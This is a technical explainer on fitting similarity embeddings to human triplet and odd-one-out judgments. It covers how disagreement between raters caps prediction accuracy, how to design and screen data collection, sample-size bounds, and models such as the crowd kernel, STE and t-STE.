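# Learning similarity from human triplet comparisons, and the limit that disagreement between people sets on prediction

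## What triplet comparisons are and why the answers vary

In a triplet comparison, a person judges which of two objects is more similar to a third. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers collect these judgments to learn how people see the similarity of words, pictures, faces or sounds. They then fit models that place the objects in a space, with similar objects closer together. Suppose 20 people are asked whether a candle is closer in meaning to a lamp or to candlelight, and 14 say candlelight and 6 say lamp. It is then unclear what a model should predict.

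The split is close to a real one. Borghesani, Armoza and colleagues (2023), in *The Three Terms Task*, put this question to 33 paid online workers, and 23 chose candlelight while 10 chose lamp. A model that has to name one answer should name candlelight, which will be right for 14 of the 20 people in the example. No improvement to the model can make a single answer right for all 20. If the model may give a probability instead, 0.7 for candlelight looks sensible, though explaining why takes a few definitions.

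### The basic terms

In the candle question, candle is the *anchor*, the object that raters compare the other two to. A *rater* is anyone who answers, often a paid online worker.

An *odd-one-out question* also shows three objects, but it has no anchor and asks which is least like the other two. *Taste Metaphors Ground Emotion Concepts Through the Shared Attribute of Valence* gives an easy example (green, blue and sour), where most people would choose sour, and a hard one (green, envy and unripe). Choosing sour is equivalent to making two triplet comparisons: green is closer to blue than to sour, and blue is closer to green than to sour. With three possible answers, a random guess is right a third of the time instead of half, so a score of 65% is further above chance than it would be in a triplet comparison. Some researchers ask for the most similar pair instead, which is equivalent. In both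 versions, the third object affects how similar the other two seem. In an example from *Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia*, cow and dolphin are an obvious pair when the third object is music, but a much less obvious one when it is calf.

An *embedding* assigns each object a point, or list of numbers, so that more similar objects are closer together. A very small one might put candle at 0, candlelight at 1 and lamp at 3. Candlelight is closer to candle than lamp is, which matches the answer the 14 gave. Much of the reason for building an embedding is that it also predicts answers to questions nobody has been asked yet. This one predicts that lamp is more similar to candlelight, at a distance of 2, than to candle, at a distance of 3.

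The *choice probability* is the probability that a randomly drawn rater gives a particular answer to a particular question. The 14–6 split gives an estimate of about 0.7 for candlelight, but the estimate is rough. If people in general were evenly divided, a sample of 20 would still split 14–6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time. The *majority answer* is the one with the highest choice probability, so with few raters the most frequent answer is only an estimate of it. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Cat, Rat, Meow* that the average rater gives the most frequent answer 82% of the time in the data that Borghesani and colleagues collected.

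*Log loss* scores a model that gives probabilities. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that occurred, and lower is better. Over *m* answers:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \hat{p}_i$$

On the candle question, a model that assigns candlelight a probability of 0.7 has a log loss of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. Assigning 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Assigning 0.9 gives 0.76, which is worse than assigning 0.5 even though candlelight is the more likely answer. The loss is lowest when the model assigns the choice probability itself, which here is 0.7.

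*Pairwise agreement* is the probability that two randomly drawn raters give the same answer to the same question. If raters split 70/30 on a question, it is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (Tamuz, Liu and colleagues, 2011) measured pairwise agreement among online workers and found 58% for the shapes of letters (is *e* more similar to *i* or to *p*?), 65% for floor tiles and 68% for neckties. A footnote in the paper equates 58% with a split of about 75/25 by squaring 0.75, but this counts only the pairs who agree on the popular answer. Including the pairs who agree on the unpopular answer raises the figure for a 75/25 split to 62.5%. Agreement of 58% implies a 70/30 split only if every question splits the same way. Agreement would also average 58% if raters were unanimous on 16% of the questions and split 50/50 on the rest.

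### Why researchers ask for comparisons instead of ratings

Similarity can also be measured by asking people to rate a pair, such as a candle and a lamp, from 1 to 9. In *Stochastic Triplet Embedding*, van der Maaten and Weinberger (2012) object that different people use different internal scales, so one rater's 7 may be another's 5, and that one person may grade inconsistently. Comparisons avoid most of the trouble with scales, since somebody who rates everything two points too high still puts the pairs in the same order. Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019), in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, make the point for psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation. They describe an unknown "response transformation" between what people perceive and the number they report, and relative judgements depend on it less. Tamuz and colleagues add that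 comparisons tire people less. *Aligned Machine* (2026) likewise states that forced choices take less mental effort and give more reliable answers than Likert scales, which are numbered rating scales.

The price is precision. A nine-point rating can separate nine levels of similarity, and a triplet comparison separates two.

Li, Malave and colleagues (2016) compared triplet choices with pairwise ratings in *Extracting Human Face Similarity Judgments*. They showed seven faces to 90 online workers, two of whom they later excluded. Each worker rated all 21 pairs on a nine-point scale and picked the most similar pair in all 35 triplets, four times over. For comparison, the researchers converted the ratings into choices by taking the highest-rated pair in each triplet. The triplet answers better predicted what the same person would answer next. The two formats did about equally well at predicting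 one person's answers from the others', and raters agreed with each other somewhat more on the converted ratings.

This result is little evidence against the argument from scales, which predicts that comparisons should do better when researchers pool different people. The conversion kept only each rater's own ordering, so it had already removed most differences in scale. The experiment mainly tests the effect of inconsistent grading, and there it favours triplets.

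### From tables of dissimilarities to models of triplets

Researchers made maps from similarity judgements before any of these models existed. In the 1950s, the psychologist Warren Torgerson set out multidimensional scaling, which takes a table of dissimilarities between all pairs of objects and finds points whose distances reproduce the table. In the same way, one could redraw the map of a country from the distances between its towns. Torgerson also discussed triplet comparisons, which psychologists came to call the "method of triads", but early approaches used the answers only to work out a table of similarities.

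Roger Shepard in 1962 and Joseph Kruskal in 1964 gave up on trustworthy numbers. Their non-metric scaling uses only the rank order of the dissimilarities. It moves the points about until the distances on the map follow that order as closely as possible, and a quantity called stress measures the mismatch that remains. The catch is that it needs the whole order. For 50 objects there are 1,225 pairs to sort, which Haghiri and colleagues reckon at about 12,570 triplet comparisons, against about 570 for a method that fits a two-dimensional map to the triplets directly. (Both figures are rough growth rates, not guarantees.)

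Direct methods, developed in machine learning from 2007 onwards, fit a map of points to the individual answers. They use a formula to convert distances on the map into choice probabilities, then adjust the points until the answers people gave have a high probability. The models of Tamuz and colleagues and of van der Maaten and Weinberger are examples.

Triplet answers contain no numbers, but they can still determine a map of the objects. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) cites a result that if the objects are points in ordinary space and the answers follow the distances between them, enough comparisons recover the points, up to shifting, turning, mirroring or resizing the whole map. When raters split 14–6 on a triplet, their answers do not all follow the same distances, so the second condition is not met.

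### Four sources of a split

Some raters do not read the question. Tamuz and colleagues found a high share of seemingly random answers in their first experiments, most of them from a few people, so they began mixing in questions on which nearly everyone agrees, as a check. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, collected odd-one-out answers about pictures of 1,854 objects. They discarded 14.83% of the answers because of signs such as long runs of responses in under a second, or a worker giving more than three different ages. But carelessness alone does not explain the candle split well. Random clickers divide evenly, so if every attentive person chose candlelight, 12 of the 20 would have to be clicking at random to produce 14–6.

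Attentive people also change their answers. Hebart and colleagues showed some workers the same question twice in one sitting, at least 16 questions apart. They used these repeats to estimate a noise ceiling, which is the highest score any predictor could expect when answers vary. For predicting people from their own answers, the ceiling was 86.3%. They treat even this as an upper bound, because the gap was short enough that people may have remembered their first answer.

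When the repeats came from different people, the ceiling fell to between 67.7% and 68.9%. This drop of nearly 20 points seems too large to attribute to memory, and it suggests that people differ from one another in lasting ways. Li and colleagues saw a similar gap with faces. Their predictions were wrong about 23% of the time when based on the same person's earlier answers and about 32% of the time when based on other people's, and they also concluded that raters differ systematically.

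Raters may disagree because the question seldom specifies which kind of similarity is meant. In a hypothetical example from Tamuz and colleagues, the anchor is a white man and the options are a black man and a white woman. Some raters will give more weight to gender and others to skin colour. Van der Maaten and Weinberger suggest that some listeners will match Michael Jackson with 2Pac, despite their different genres, because both have died. Knowledge can also affect the answer. A red apple looks like a red tomato, but somebody who knows botany may match it with a yellow quince, which belongs to the same family (the example is from *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task*). In real data from Borghesani and colleagues, 14 people matched mallet with chainsaw and 5 matched it with tambourine, presumably because those 5 were thinking of percussion. None of these answers is a mistake,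 and *Aligned Machine* notes that research on human judgement often treats disagreement as a sign of several reasonable interpretations. Ambiguous questions don't always divide people, though. Most raters say that cat is closer to meow than to rat, although rat is the same type of thing.

The remaining questions are those whose options are about equally similar to the anchor. Raters in *The Three Terms Task* split 13–12 on whether a coffeemaker is closer to a kitchenette or a thermos. The same raters also scored each pair of words on a continuous scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 9. Jean averaged 7.41 with pant and 7.66 with denim, and raters split 15–21 between the two. Abacus averaged 2.25 with chopstick and 7.08 with calculator, and 22 of 24 raters chose calculator. Across the whole set, agreement rose with the gap between the two averages (correlation 0.8).

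The correlation does not prove that near-ties cause the disagreement, because two camps with strong and opposite opinions would also produce nearly equal averages. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers had experts arrange 20 policy statements at a time on a canvas, with more similar statements closer together, and read triplet answers off the distances. They then compared pairs of experts, keeping only the triplets in which both had placed one statement several times as far from the anchor as the other. Agreement rose as they increased the required ratio between the two distances. At a ratio of about 3.1, their reliability score reached 0.8. That score equals twice the pairwise agreement minus one, so two experts gave the same answer 90% of the time. Disagreement between opposed camps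 would have survived this filter, because people with strong opinions place things clearly. So much of the disagreement among these experts was over near-ties. But each panel had only six experts, whom the researchers had picked for a shared outlook, so the result may well be different for a general crowd.

### Why pooled answers cannot separate the sources

Three of these explanations fit the candle split equally well. If a large crowd split in the same proportions as the 20 raters, how often would a second answer match the first?

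| What the raters do | Match, second answer from a different rater | Match, second answer from the same rater |
|---|---|---|
| 12 in 20 click at random, 8 always choose candlelight | 58% | 70% |
| Everyone wavers and chooses candlelight 70% of the time | 58% | 58% |
| 14 in 20 always choose candlelight, 6 always choose lamp | 58% | 100% |

A near-tie is a property of the question, so it has no row of its own. People waver on it, or small lasting preferences are just enough to tip each person one way.

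Answers from different people therefore give only the choice probability, and telling the rows of the table apart requires repeated answers from the same person. Most large collections have neither kind of repeat for most questions. Hebart and colleagues kept 4.70 million answers, but 1,854 objects allow 1.06 billion odd-one-out questions, so apart from the small sets they repeated on purpose, nearly every question they asked was answered only once. The candle question would have a single answer, "candlelight" or "lamp", which is not enough to recover the 70/30 split or choose between the rows. An embedding can estimate the missing probability from related questions, but the estimate is only as good as the embedding, and it would still fit every row.

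To judge a model on triplet comparisons, researchers have to collect the comparisons with enough repeats to reveal disagreement, and fit an embedding that gives probabilities. They also have to model the disagreement, as far as the data allow, and use it to calculate the highest score any predictor could reach. They can then compare the model's score with that maximum instead of with 100%.

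## Choosing which comparisons to collect, how many, and from whom

Researchers usually pay raters by the screen, so it matters how much they can learn from each one.

### Question formats

In *VICE*, a paper mainly about fitting embeddings, Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) prefer questions without an anchor because they suspect that an anchor steers people towards a single feature. Given a fire engine as the anchor, a rater might think "red" and pick the redder option. Without an anchor, the rater has to weigh three pairs, and one feature will seldom be enough to choose between them. In *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019) lean towards using an anchor because they think that people without one need some feature to order the objects by. Neither group tested its view by comparing the two formats directly.

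The third object affects the answer in both formats, so researchers show each pair with many third objects and average the results. *Core dimensions of human material perception* did this with anchored triplets drawn from 600 photographs.

The wording of the question also matters. Raters complained to Tamuz and colleagues that they did not know what "similar" meant, so for neckties the researchers asked them to imagine a shopper whose chosen tie was out of stock and to click on the best substitute. They did not test whether this changed the answers. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used three versions of the odd-one-out task for the same 190 objects, one each about appearance, concept and context. A narrower question should remove some of the disagreement over which kind of similarity is meant, but the resulting noise ceiling applies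 only to that question.

Larger displays produce more triplets per screen. In *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014) showed raters an anchor beside a grid of *n* pictures and asked them to mark the *k* most similar to it. Every marked picture counts as closer to the anchor than every unmarked one, which gives *k*(*n* − *k*) triplets. In *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, Roads and Love (2020) surrounded the anchor with eight pictures and asked for the two best matches, in order. Canal and colleagues had raters rank a handful of objects.

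The last column of the table gives the maximum information, in bits, that one screen can provide. This maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

| What the rater does | Triplets per screen | Possible answers | Most information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Picks the odd one out of three | 2 | 3 | 1.6 |
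| Ranks four against an anchor | 6 | 24 | 4.6 |
| Picks the best and second best of eight | 13 | 56 | 5.8 |
| Marks four of sixteen, in no order | 48 | 1,820 | 10.8 |

### What a grid saves

Wilber and colleagues tried several grid sizes on 100 photographs of food, asking online workers which foods taste most similar. With four picks from sixteen, 408 screens cost $5.10 and gave 19,199 triplets. The same money would have bought 408 single questions, and so 408 triplets. (Multiplying 408 by 48 gives 19,584, and the shortfall is about what one would expect from triplets coming up twice by chance.)

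An embedding built from $0.75 worth of grids was about as accurate as one built from $5.00 worth of single questions, although at those prices it took about seven grid triplets to match one single triplet. The comparison is somewhat artificial because the single answers were simulated. Single questions were too expensive to collect in bulk, so the researchers fitted an embedding to all the grid answers and used it to generate the single answers. They then scored every format against that same embedding. If anything, this favours the single questions, because their answers could never contradict the embedding used as the standard.

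All 48 triplets from one screen come from the same four clicks, so they are not independent evidence. A screen can carry at most 10.8 bits (see the table), whereas 48 separate questions could carry up to 48. If a rater is thinking about sweetness, that affects the whole screen. Some foods also resemble many others, so raters mark them often. In a sample of 59,520 grid triplets, each food appeared about 1,785 times on average, with a standard deviation of 187, compared with a standard deviation of 35.5 for random triplets. Grid triplets were still less useful than random ones in simulations where workers never made a mistake, so carelessness cannot fully explain the difference.

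Canal and colleagues remark that researchers often model triplets as independent when they are not. Error bars are too narrow if they are calculated from the number of triplets instead of the number of screens or raters. A random split into training and test triplets will also put answers from the same four clicks in both sets, which inflates the model's test accuracy. Putting all the triplets from a screen in the same set avoids this inflation.

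Part of the saving also comes from paying workers less. Workers took a median of 3.6 seconds to mark one of four and 9.6 seconds to mark four of sixteen. At a cent per screen, the grid of sixteen lowered median pay from $10.09 an hour to $3.76, below the $6 that one workers' forum gave as a minimum. If hourly pay were equal, the grid's advantage would shrink from nearly seven times to perhaps two and a half, which is still a good reason to use one.

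Canal and colleagues found that response time increased only modestly for sets of up to seven objects, including the anchor. Answers about sets of five were also more coherent than answers about sets of three, possibly because the extra objects made it clearer what to compare. People may therefore answer a triplet differently when it is part of a larger set than when it is shown alone, and a ceiling on prediction accuracy measured in one format may not hold in another.

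### How many comparisons are enough

With *n* objects there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 odd-one-out questions, and three times as many anchored ones, since any of the three objects can be the anchor. For small sets, researchers can ask every question. *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* used 45 objects and divided the 14,190 possible odd-one-out questions into 43 groups of 330. The THINGS collection allows 1.06 billion questions, far too many to ask. Asking each one once would cost $5.3 million at the half cent per answer that Hebart and colleagues paid, and would take one person 96 years without a break at their workers' median speed.

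Most of these questions are redundant if the objects fit in a space of few dimensions. A map of *n* objects in *d* dimensions has only *n*·*d* numbers. Finding an object's place among *n* others takes roughly log *n* yes-or-no answers, much as you can find a word in a dictionary by repeatedly halving the pages left to search. This suggests that a number of comparisons proportional to *d*·*n*·log *n* should be enough.

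Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, proved a result of this form. Suppose that a researcher draws *m* triplets independently and uniformly at random, and that the answers are noisy. Let *R* be the expected loss of an embedding on a new question. Then, with high probability,

$$R(\text{fitted}) - R(\text{true}) \le C\sqrt{\frac{d\,n\log n}{m}} + \frac{C'}{\sqrt{m}}$$

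where *C* and *C′* do not depend on *n*, *d* or *m*. Halving the gap takes four times as many answers. The gap is measured from the loss of the true map, which is above zero whenever raters disagree, so extra data cannot push a model's expected loss below that level.

The constants are too large for planning a study. With log loss and all points within distance 1 of the centre, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 for 100 objects in three dimensions would take about 160 million answers, but there are only 485,100 possible anchored questions about that many objects.

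In *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics*, Haghiri, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) simulated triplet answers from the distances between points scattered in a three-dimensional cube, then flipped 10% of the answers at random. With 3·*n*·log₂ *n* answers for *n* objects, the fitted maps stayed about equally accurate as *n* grew to 300. For 100 objects, that is roughly 2,000 answers, or 0.4% of the possible questions.

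People's answers are harder to predict than simulated answers in which some distance comparisons are flipped. When the same researchers collected answers about 100 distorted versions of a landscape photograph, pooling about four sessions of 2,000 questions improved accuracy by roughly five points over one session, and further sessions did not help. Other researchers have used similar or slightly larger numbers. Tamuz and colleagues needed 30 to 40 triplets per object for sets of up to a few hundred objects. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* follows a recommendation of 900 to 1,500 trials for 30 samples in three to five dimensions, which is about twice *d*·*n*·log₂ *n*.

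### A sample-size bound and how loose it is

Muttenthaler and colleagues derived a bound that researchers can work out before collecting anything. Suppose each of the *n*·*d* numbers in an embedding can take only five values, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. There are then 5<sup>*nd*</sup> possible embeddings. Take any one of them and test it on *m* random answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its error rate on those answers is at least ε below its true error rate is at most e<sup>−2ε²*m*</sup>. The probability that this happens to at least one of the embeddings is at most 5<sup>*nd*</sup> times as large. Keeping that product below a small number δ requires

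$$m \ge \frac{n d \ln 5 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With their choices of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this becomes *m* ≥ 50·(*n*·*d*·ln 5 + ln 1000). For 36 foods in 5 dimensions:

$$50 \times (180 \times 1.609 + 6.9) \approx 15{,}000$$

For the 1,854 THINGS objects in 44 dimensions:

$$50 \times (81{,}576 \times 1.609 + 6.9) \approx 6.6 \text{ million}$$

(The fitted embeddings contained values up to about 2.6. Covering that range in steps of 0.5 takes seven values instead of five, which adds about a fifth to both totals.)

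In practice, much less data than the bound was enough. For 36 foods, there are 7,140 possible odd-one-out questions, fewer than half of the 15,000. Embeddings fitted to 45% of the food data predicted answers to unseen questions 69% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For THINGS, about 1.5 million answers, less than a quarter of the bound, brought the model's accuracy within four percentage points of the estimated ceiling. With a tenth of those answers, its predictions were still well above chance.

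The bound is conservative because it has to hold for all 5<sup>*nd*</sup> embeddings at once, including ones that no fitting method would choose. The guarantee is also fairly weak. It only limits how far the true error rate can exceed the training error rate, here to 10 percentage points, so an embedding could satisfy it and still predict badly. Tightening the margin to 5 points would raise the THINGS figure to 26 million.

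The amount of data needed also depends on what the embedding is for. When Hebart and colleagues went from 1.46 million answers to 4.70 million, overall accuracy did not improve, but predictions of similarity within a category, such as between two animals, improved on seven of eight outside datasets.

### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

The model can often already predict the answers to randomly chosen questions, so adaptive selection tries to avoid such questions. Tamuz and colleagues start with about ten random triplets per anchor and fit a first map. They then choose a new question for each object *a* as follows.

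1. They treat the positions of all the other objects as known, and suppose that *a* is equally likely to be at any of those positions.
2. They multiply the probability of each position by the probability that an object there would have received the answers given about *a* so far, using their formula for turning distances into choice probabilities. Rescaled to sum to 1, the results form the posterior, τ, which gives the current probability of each position.
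3. For a candidate pair *b* and *c*, they calculate the probability *p* that the next rater will choose *b*. They also calculate what the posterior would become after either answer, τ<sub>*b*</sub> or τ<sub>*c*</sub>.
4. They pick the pair with the largest expected information gain, H(τ) − *p*·H(τ<sub>*b*</sub>) − (1 − *p*)·H(τ<sub>*c*</sub>). H is entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a distribution is.

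After each round of answers, they refit the map and repeat the process, typically 25 times. They search only a random sample of pairs to save time.

Asking a question on which raters are known to split 50/50 gives little information about where the items lie. Suppose *a* is equally likely to be in one of two places, X or Y, so the entropy of its position is 1 bit. On one question, raters would choose *b* 90% of the time if *a* is at X and 10% of the time if it is at Y, so the model predicts a 50/50 split. Either answer makes one place 90% likely and cuts the entropy to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. On a second question, raters would split evenly wherever *a* is. The model again predicts 50/50, but neither answer changes the posterior, so the gain is zero. Choosing the questions whose predicted answers are closest to 50/50 would not distinguish between these two.

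Canal and colleagues write the same quantity as the entropy of the next answer minus the entropy it would still have if the map were known. The first term makes the quantity smaller for predictable questions, and the second makes it smaller for ambiguous ones. Canal and colleagues consider the positions of all the objects in the question, whereas Tamuz and colleagues consider only the anchor's.

In the idealised case where the objects form a tree, choosing questions adaptively can reduce the number needed exponentially. The savings with real people have been smaller. On a mixture of 225 ties, tiles and flags, Tamuz and colleagues found that 10 random and 12 adaptive triplets per object did as well as 35 random ones, so random selection needed about 60% more. Wilber and colleagues tried this adaptive method on their food pictures and concluded that it did not beat random selection, although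 their table shows an error of 0.40 for it and 0.48 for random triplets at a budget of $1. The best grid reached 0.23 at the same budget. In a larger experiment with 3,000 food images, Canal and colleagues found that adaptive selection did beat random selection, and that the advantage was greater for sets of five than for triplets.

Adaptive selection is most attractive when the set is very large. Roads and Love wanted to cover 50,000 photographs, and most random screens would have shown unrelated things, such as a fire truck, a banana and a squid. They expected idiosyncratic or random answers to such screens, so they mostly drew the options from the 500 images nearest the anchor on the current map. They added other screens to catch images stuck in the wrong part of the map. The map of the full set was still changing after 384,277 screens.

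Questions selected this way are a poor sample for measuring the ceiling on prediction. They may exclude questions on which people disagree, or include too many about near neighbours, where choices are closer. Roads and Love had the opposite problem with their random screens, which they did not call a proper test set because so few contained similar images. Measuring the ceiling for random questions requires a random sample of them, whatever questions the researcher uses for training.

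### New questions or repeats

With a fixed number of answers, repeating triplets leaves room for fewer different ones. Haghiri and colleagues simulated two ways of using the same number of answers: asking 2,000 triplets three or five times each and taking the majority vote, or drawing triplets at random for every answer. Random triplets gave better maps for 100 objects, while repeats were slightly better for 20 objects at moderate noise levels. However, 20 objects allow only 3,420 different anchored questions, so the 6,000 or more random draws also included many repeats.

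Asking a new question usually improves a fitted embedding more than repeating an old one, because the embedding can pool answers to related questions. Measuring a noise ceiling still requires repeats.

One solution is to collect a large training set without repeats and a small test set with many. The earlier THINGS collection had nearly 1.5 million training answers and a separate test set of 1,000 random triplets, each asked 25 times. Those 25,000 test answers were under 2% of the total. If answers to a triplet split 70/30, 25 of them estimate the larger share with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That is imprecise for one triplet, but much of the error averages out over 1,000. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* instead asked all 1,218 triplets four times, partly to calculate a ceiling. Three quarters of its answers were therefore repeats, yet the standard error for a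 70/30 triplet was still 23 points.

### How the THINGS answers were collected

Hebart and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They told the workers to focus on the object in each photograph but did not say what should make an object the odd one out. They paid $0.10 for each set of 20 questions, and workers could do as many sets as they liked.

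14,025 workers gave 5.52 million answers, of which 4.70 million from 12,340 workers remained after screening. The researchers chose triplets at random but kept the pairs balanced. Every pair of objects appeared at least once, and about eight times on average, so each was shown with only a few of the 1,852 possible third objects.

About 125,000 of the remaining answers belong to four repeat sets. Two sets cover the same 1,000 triplets, one with the same-worker repeats and the other with the different-worker repeats. The other two sets each used 1,000 new triplets to check that quality stayed stable during collection.

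### Screening out carelessness without removing minority views

The THINGS researchers excluded workers mainly for how they behaved. They checked the ages that workers reported, and excluded anyone who, in at least five sets of 20 questions, gave over a quarter of the answers in under 0.8 seconds and over half in under 1.1 seconds. They also excluded people whose clicks were too repetitive over 200 or more questions. None of these checks depends on which object a worker thought was odd, so someone with unusual opinions should be no more likely to be excluded than anyone else.

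Such rules can still exclude careful people. The earlier THINGS collection counted workers as too repetitive if more than 40% of their clicks were on one of the three positions. If objects are placed in random positions, a careful worker has about a 6% chance of exceeding that limit after exactly 200 questions, and almost no chance after 1,000. Excluding these workers loses some data but should not favour any particular view.

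Checks on the answers themselves are riskier, because they can exclude people who sincerely disagree. Tamuz and colleagues included questions that nearly everybody answers the same way, which made up 20% of the total. Haghiri and colleagues hid 20 obvious questions in each online session and dropped the 7 of 60 sessions with more than 20% of these wrong, but warned against excluding people whose behaviour merely fails to fit a hypothesis. Roads and Love used a safer check. They included a mirror image of the anchor among the options, and it is hard to think of an opinion that would lead someone to pass over it. They also gave less weight to sessions with middling scores on these checks, and dropped only those with the worst scores.

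An obvious question is a safe test of attention only if attentive people have no reason to disagree on the answer. The question about cat, meow and rat would be a bad one, because the minority who choose rat have a good reason. In the candle example, dropping everyone who disagreed with the majority would turn a 14–6 split into 14–0 and raise the ceiling on prediction accuracy to 100%, even though nobody had been careless.

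Repeating a question does little to identify careless raters when the question is hard. Canal and colleagues repeated one question in each batch of 25 and discarded the batch if the answers differed. If a careful person would choose one answer to a triplet 70% of the time, that person gives the same answer twice 58% of the time, and someone clicking at random does so 50% of the time. The check hardly separates them, and it makes the people who remain look more consistent than they are. It works much better on easy questions. Any exclusion can move the ceiling on prediction accuracy, so it helps to calculate the ceiling both with and without the excluded raters.

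### Laboratory and online raters

Haghiri and colleagues ran their landscape experiment in a laboratory and on Mechanical Turk. The eight laboratory participants, all students, sat in a dark room and each answered 6,000 questions over three sessions, after 100 practice questions. Each online worker answered about 2,000 in one session. Prediction accuracy was about five points lower for the online answers, which also varied more from person to person.

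The main comparison fitted a separate map for each person and tested it on that person's other answers. Disagreement between people cannot lower that score, so the five-point difference probably reflects less consistent answering. In both settings, people's own maps predicted their answers only slightly more accurately than another person's map did, so these raters seem to have seen the distortions in much the same way. The larger gap between individuals in THINGS suggests that this agreement does not extend to the looser question of which object is the odd one out.

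A laboratory study can collect many repeats from the same person, but eight students are too few to estimate how a population's answers divide. Online collection reaches thousands of people, though some contribute far more answers than others. In Roads and Love's full dataset, the median participant contributed about 0.01% of the screens and the busiest 1.16%. The choice probability refers to the answer of a randomly drawn rater, but drawing at random from all the answers favors the people who gave the most. Tamuz and colleagues limited how many tasks one person could do in a day, and a researcher can also weight the answers so that each person counts equally.

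The raters for the datasets in *VICE* were all Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, and Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that a chef might sort foods differently. We could not learn how well a model could predict chefs from a ceiling measured on these workers.

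## Turning distances into choice probabilities and fitting the embedding

To fit an embedding, researchers need a rule for scoring how well an arrangement of points agrees with the answers they collected. Four rules from 2007 to 2012 are still the usual starting points. They differ in whether and how they convert distances into choice probabilities.

In the formulas below, *a* is the anchor, *b* and *c* are the two options, and $D_b$ and $D_c$ are the squared distances on the map from *a* to *b* and *c*. The probability that a rater judges *a* closer to *b* than to *c* is *p*. For a single answer, *b* is the option the rater chose.

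### A margin penalty without probabilities

Generalized non-metric multidimensional scaling is the oldest of the four. In 2007, Agarwal, Lanckriet and colleagues, in *Generalized Non-metric Multidimensional Scaling*, required the chosen option to be closer by a margin of 1 and penalised any shortfall:

$$\text{penalty} = \max(0,\; 1 + D_b - D_c)$$

Without the margin, a map with every object at the same point would incur no penalty. The margin could be any positive number instead of 1, because it only sets the units of the map. The full method also penalises the sum of the points' squared distances from the centre, which keeps the map small and tends to flatten it into few dimensions.

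Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the perception of gloss. They rendered the same model rabbit in 55 materials, and 75 people each answered 200 triplet comparisons. The best map got 21.3% of held-out answers wrong, whereas distances computed from physical measurements of the materials got 37.5% wrong. Pairs of raters disagreed on about 17% of comparisons, so the researchers took 17% as the lowest achievable error and called their map "very nearly the best possible". That probably overstates how close the map is to the limit. If every question divided people in the same proportion, 17% disagreement would mean a split of about 91–9, and a model that always gave the majority answer would be wrong only 9% of the time. The lowest achievable error is 17% only if all the disagreement comes from evenly divided questions.

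The margin penalty cannot recover a choice probability, even with unlimited repeats. If *m* is lamp's squared distance from candle minus candlelight's, the total penalty for the 14–6 candle split is 14(1 − *m*) + 6(1 + *m*) = 20 − 8*m* while *m* is between −1 and 1. The penalty falls until *m* reaches 1, then rises. A split of 11–9 or 19–1 would also put the minimum at *m* = 1, so this question on its own leads to the same distances whether raters only slightly prefer candlelight or nearly all choose it.

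### Three formulas for a choice probability

Tamuz and colleagues wanted a formula that depends only on the ratio of the distances, because many human perceptual systems respond to ratios in this way. Their crowd kernel sets

$$p = \frac{\mu + D_c}{2\mu + D_b + D_c}$$

where μ is a small positive number. If μ were zero, halving or doubling the map would change nothing, and a fitting program could drift towards enormous or tiny maps. Tamuz and colleagues therefore add μ and fix every point at distance 1 from the origin. The constant also limits how confident the model can be. Two points on that sphere have a squared distance of at most 4, so with μ = 0.1 no probability can exceed 4.1/4.2, or about 0.98.

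van der Maaten and Weinberger print this formula with $D_b$ in the numerator, so in their paper a high value means that the map fits the answer badly. They then minimise its logarithm. In the notation used here that is log(1 − *p*), and minimising it is not equivalent to minimising the log loss, −log *p*.

Their own method, stochastic triplet embedding (STE), replaces the ratio with exponentials:

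$$p = \frac{e^{-D_b}}{e^{-D_b} + e^{-D_c}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{D_b - D_c}}$$

Here *p* depends on the difference between the squared distances. (Softmax models for odd-one-out questions extend the same idea to three possible answers.)

Exponentials shrink very fast, so STE gives almost no probability to an option that is clearly further away. The heavy-tailed version, t-STE, replaces the exponential with a function that shrinks more slowly, taken from Student's *t* distribution:

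$$p = \frac{(1 + D_b/\alpha)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}}{(1 + D_b/\alpha)^{-(\alpha+1)/2} + (1 + D_c/\alpha)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}}$$

Van der Maaten and Weinberger set α to one less than the number of dimensions, so α = 1 for a two-dimensional map. The formula then simplifies to (1 + $D_c$)/(2 + $D_b$ + $D_c$), which is the crowd kernel with μ = 1. Wilber, Kwak and colleagues pointed out this connection in *Learning Concept Embeddings with Combined Human-Machine Expertise* and believed they were the first to notice it. The two methods still differ in practice because t-STE, unlike the crowd kernel, does not confine the points to a sphere.

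### What the size of the map means

Suppose the squared distances from the anchor are 1 to *b* and 2 to *c*. Doubling the whole map multiplies both by four.

| Method | *p* with squared distances 1 and 2 | *p* with squared distances 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd kernel (μ = 0) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| STE | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| t-STE (α = 1) | 0.600 | 0.643 |

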